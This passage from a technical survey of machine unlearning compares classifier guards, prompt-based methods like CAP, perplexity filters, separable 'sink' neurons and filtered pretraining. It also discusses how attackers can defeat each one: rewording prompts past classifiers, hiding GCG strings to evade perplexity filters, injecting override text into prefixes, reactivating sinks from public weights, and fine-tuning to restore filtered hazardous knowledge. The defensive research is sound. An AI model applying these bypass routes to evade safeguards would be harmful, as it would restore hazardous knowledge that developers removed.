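Under attack, the defence depends on the classifier, because any prompt it misses reaches the original model, which still has all its knowledge. Liu and colleagues assume that attackers' prompts resemble those the classifier was built for, which is optimistic when the attack consists of rewording prompts. Suppose the classifier catches 98% of all rewordings of a question about Maren Tollefsby's birthplace. If its misses are independent, an attacker who tries 100 rewordings has a $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, chance of getting at least one through. However, the operator can log these attempts and retrain the classifier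 on them without changing the main model.

### In-context unlearning

*In-Context Unlearning* (2023) uses the prompt to make a model act as if it had forgotten something. The original version was for text classification. To forget one film review, the operator puts that review in the prompt with the wrong label, adds a few other reviews with correct labels, and then asks the real question. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this tests classification rather than knowledge, and that getting a model to produce wrong answers isn't forgetting. The method also creates a privacy risk, because the text to be forgotten is now in the prompt and a user might get the model to repeat it.

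Gupta and colleagues adapted the method to TOFU by showing the model correct answers about other authors and a wrong answer to the forgotten question. They also tested soft prompts, which are trained embeddings placed before the question. The table gives forget quality, for which the usual pass mark is 0.05.

| Share of authors to forget | In-context unlearning | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.405 | 0.266 |
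| 5% | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.001 |

In-context unlearning passed on the two smaller splits and failed on the largest. Soft prompts passed only on the smallest and cut the model's utility to about 0.23, roughly half what the other methods kept. Gupta and colleagues left both methods out of their attack tests because both had already done so badly on plain questions.

### CAP

*CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write a protective prefix for each query. During training, the small model writes prefixes for a frozen Llama 2 7B and learns by reinforcement from Llama's answers. For each question, it writes some prefixes meant to suppress the answer and others meant to preserve it. The reward depends on the information in the replies, whether they match the right answer, and how close the prefix is to a target length.

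The information part comes from a mutual-information formula that is too hard to compute directly, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with embeddings of whole texts. For a suppressing prefix, the penalty is

$$\|z_f-z_q\|_2-\|z_f-z_a\|_2,$$

where $z_f$, $z_q$ and $z_a$ stand for the reply, the question and the right answer. A reply naming Osterfell might lie 0.9 from the question and 0.1 from the right answer, for a penalty of 0.8. A reply that the model doesn't know this author might lie 0.5 from the question and 0.9 from the answer, for a penalty of −0.4, so training favours prefixes that lead to the second reply.

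At inference time, the small model writes several candidate prefixes, and the main model follows an added instruction to pick or lightly edit one. The method doesn't require access to the main model's weights, so Wang and colleagues could also test it on commercial models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | WMDP biology, original | In-context unlearning | CAP | MMLU, original | In-context unlearning | CAP |
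|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.9 | 24.8 | 54.1 | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6 | 46.0 | 32.5 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6 | 33.2 | 30.3 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 84.7 | 81.5 | 80.6 |

CAP was clearly better than in-context unlearning on the two smaller models. On GPT-4.1, it was less than three points better at forgetting and about one point worse on general knowledge. On Zephyr, embedding-corrupted prompts did as well as CAP on biology, at 24.7%, and scored 58.9% on MMLU, compared with 54.1% for the unaltered model. That gain is strange for a method that leaves ordinary prompts alone, and the two MMLU scores may come from different test conditions.

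With in-context unlearning, Zephyr scored only 15.9% on the cybersecurity questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Chance can't explain that gap over almost two thousand questions. Either many of the model's replies were malformed, or the wrong answers in the prompt led it to avoid the right option, which it could do reliably only if it retained the knowledge needed to identify that option.

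Wang and colleagues then ran attack prompts from RWKU. They name seven of its nine attack types, leaving out background hints and translation. They report that CAP's scores stayed stable, while in-context unlearning revealed more under attack and methods that change the weights were also vulnerable. They attribute in-context unlearning's weakness to its fixed set of examples, which contains nothing like an attack prompt, whereas CAP generates a prefix to suit each query.

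That is plausible, but the attacks were fixed prompts not designed to target CAP. The small model also reads the attacker's text, so a query could be worded to make it write an ineffective prefix, or to tell the main model to disregard what came before. The scoring also measured overlap with the reference answer, and CAP mostly produces refusals, which overlap little with it. RWKU's instruction-only method had already shown that a model can score low on these prompts while keeping all its knowledge. Wang and colleagues list as an advantage that removing the prefix restores everything.

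### Filters for unnatural text

Without knowing anything about the forgotten subject, a filter can look for the gibberish that GCG usually produces. The usual measure is perplexity, which a second language model computes from the probability of each token $t_i$ given the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\,|\,t_{<i})\right).$$

If the tokens of an ordinary question have a typical probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10. A 20-token GCG string whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.0001 has a perplexity of 10,000, so it stands out. But if the same string follows 200 ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 19. A filter should therefore score short stretches of text and compare the highest perplexity with its threshold. The threshold can't be too strict, because many models also assign low probability to computer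 code, chemical names and uncommon languages.

Role-play prompts and prompts written by a language model, such as REBEL's, pass this kind of filter easily. The misspelled trigger words that defeated RMU look like typos, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many innocent users.

An attacker can also add a fluency penalty to a gradient search, which steers it towards strings that read more like normal text. The search then has fewer strings to choose from, which may weaken the attack, as it perhaps did in the less successful of the two studies of Zephyr's RMU version. A filter may therefore be worth running even if attackers know about it, because it forces them to constrain their search.

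### Hosted services and public weights

These defences suit a company that runs the model on its own servers. Every query passes through its software, so it can respond to a deletion request as soon as it has a classifier or a prefix writer for the subject. A company renting someone else's model can do the same. Each query needs some extra computation, and CAP also adds a short delay and uses a little of the prompt space.

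These protections no longer work once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier, the prefix or the perplexity filter. That gives them the original model, so they don't need an attack.

### Storing each source in parts that can be switched off

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, describes a method that prepares a model for removal of data during the first training run. The method divides the neurons in each feed-forward layer into a shared backbone, which is active on every document, and a pool of "sinks". Each source of text uses only a few sinks. A source can be an article, a publisher's books or a cluster of pages on one topic. In the main experiment, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each source used 100 sinks.

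A random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks the 100 sinks, so the same source always gets the same ones. The layer's activations $h$ are then multiplied by a mask $m_s$, which is 1 for the backbone and for the sinks of source $s$, and 0 everywhere else:

$$h'=h\odot m_s.$$

Training sorts facts between the backbone and the sinks without anyone labelling which belong where. Suppose only one article gives Osterfell as Tollefsby's birthplace. Each time the model trains on that article, the update moves both the backbone and the article's sinks towards the fact. Between those updates, other documents keep changing the backbone while the article's sinks stay mostly inactive, so the sinks learn the fact sooner. Once the sinks predict it, little error remains to train the backbone on it, and any trace there fades. Facts repeated across many sources, however, end up in the backbone.

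The program compares the prompt with each source and switches on the sinks of the closest match. To forget a source, the operator makes sure its mask is never used.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article and kept the facts that other articles also contained. Retraining without the article had a similar effect. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

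### The GCG test on the Harry Potter books

The attack test used another one-billion-parameter model, trained on web text plus the seven Harry Potter novels, with the novels as one source among about 5,000. A comparison model of the same size was not trained on the novels. The test used GCG to search for short strings that would make each model reproduce passages from the books, and scored the results by adversarial compression. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model trained on the novels did about the same as the comparison model. When fine-tuned on part of the books, both models also learned the rest at about the same speed.

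This test is stronger evidence than most because few attack tests include such a comparison. But it covers only exact passages, and a model that fails to reproduce a paragraph might still answer a role-play question about the plot. The model with its sinks off did match the comparison model on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions, but those were asked without an attack.

In these tests, turning off the Harry Potter sinks meant activating the sinks of the next most similar source instead. The Harry Potter weights were still in the file. That is fine for a hosted service, but someone with the weights and the source's name could regenerate the mask and reactivate the Harry Potter sinks. A developer releasing the model would have to permanently set those neurons' weights to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues describe but didn't do in the tests.

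Permanent deletions also do cumulative damage, because articles share sink neurons. With the Wikipedia settings, each deletion disables 100 of the 8,000 sinks, or 1.25%. After $k$ deletions, the share of sinks still working is about $0.9875^k$, which falls to one half at 55 deletions. A larger pool would slow the loss, but thousands of articles couldn't be deleted this way without losing the model's other knowledge.

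At this size, the method didn't lower average performance on four general benchmarks: the model scored 56.0% and a standard model 55.5%. The main drawback is that the developer must train from scratch and decide in advance what the sources are. The method is also designed to keep facts that several sources share, so it may not remove facts about someone who asks to be forgotten but appears in hundreds of articles. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested models above one billion parameters, and they leave open how to keep the sources separate during later stages, such as training a base model to be an assistant.

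### Filtered pretraining under attack prompts

The simplest way to stop a model revealing something is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without texts related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the documents flagged for the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

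They attacked the models with GCG and with prompts containing 16 solved questions. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. Filtering resisted GCG better than circuit breaking did on average, but it was less effective against the solved questions. The filtered model still resisted both attacks better than the unfiltered one. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the model resistant to the solved questions as well.

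O'Brien and colleagues got very different results depending on how they scored the answers. When the filtered models rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance, and attacks raised their scores only a little. When the models saw all the options together, an attack on their internal activations raised the scores surprisingly far. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, the filtered models show how much an attack can raise scores when a model has little knowledge to recover, a baseline that tests on WMDP usually lack.

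The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, far more than methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect these models.

Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract. In a test of unlearning, such answers would count as information injection. They still matter for a deployed model because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a model with a search tool can fetch what its training left out. *Deep Ignorance* notes that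 an attacker could then read the search results without the model's help.

These were fairly weak models, trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology, and none had been trained to chat. The results don't show how a filtered assistant would respond to role-play prompts, or whether a much stronger model could infer the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to put the knowledge back

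Later work is less encouraging about filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and measured how many tokens of medical papers a model then needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried adding a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The results are for models with about one billion parameters.

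| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent during training made the attack take about 20 times longer, but the model did slightly worse on general questions. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here ordinary training continued after each ascent step and could repair the damage. Glarou and Jaggi ran no prompt attacks, so it isn't known whether the suppression helps against them.

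Even two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, and *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to 300 million. The two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning enough specialised facts to answer WMDP questions. The result still depends on the field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little fine-tuning reversed filtering in models trained on protein sequences.

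Filtering also depends on finding the right documents, and the model can still learn the dangerous material from any that are missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes directing that material into removable parameters instead, somewhat like the sinks. It cites earlier work in which this approach still worked when the developer had labelled only half of the harmful examples, because the unlabelled ones tended to end up in the same parameters.

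### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material on hacking from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, and from the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

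The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about nine-tenths of its original score and was still better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that exploiting a software flaw mostly takes general skill in reading and writing code, which Moonshot meant to keep. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, a description that doesn't fit hacking well. The model may also have learned a good deal about security in the main part of pretraining, which neither news report says Moonshot filtered.

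The 81% is also a score without an attack. Neither report mentions tests with attack prompts or fine-tuning, either of which could raise it.

### Choosing between them

| | Filters and added prompts | Separable storage | Leaving the data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who can only send prompts | Works until a prompt gets past the filter | Matched a retrained model under GCG, at one billion parameters | Resisted GCG, but not facts supplied in the prompt |
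| Attacker with the weights | No protection | Needs permanent deletion, which the tests didn't cover | Resistance ranges from 0.1 million to over 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, depending on the test |
| Main cost | Extra computation on every query | Training from scratch with sources defined in advance | Training from scratch, and the loss of some harmless data |
| Removal on later request | Yes, without changing the weights | Yes, if the request matches a source | Only by training again |

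The right choice depends on when the developer learns what must be removed. Laboratory knowledge about pathogens is known to be hazardous before training starts, so a developer planning to publish its weights can leave it out, and has little reason to train on it and try to unlearn it afterwards. A publisher's books suit separable storage, since the developer knows which files they are and may later lose the right to use them. Private individuals usually complain after the model is in use. A hosted service can then add a filter quickly and leave the documents out of the training data for its next model.
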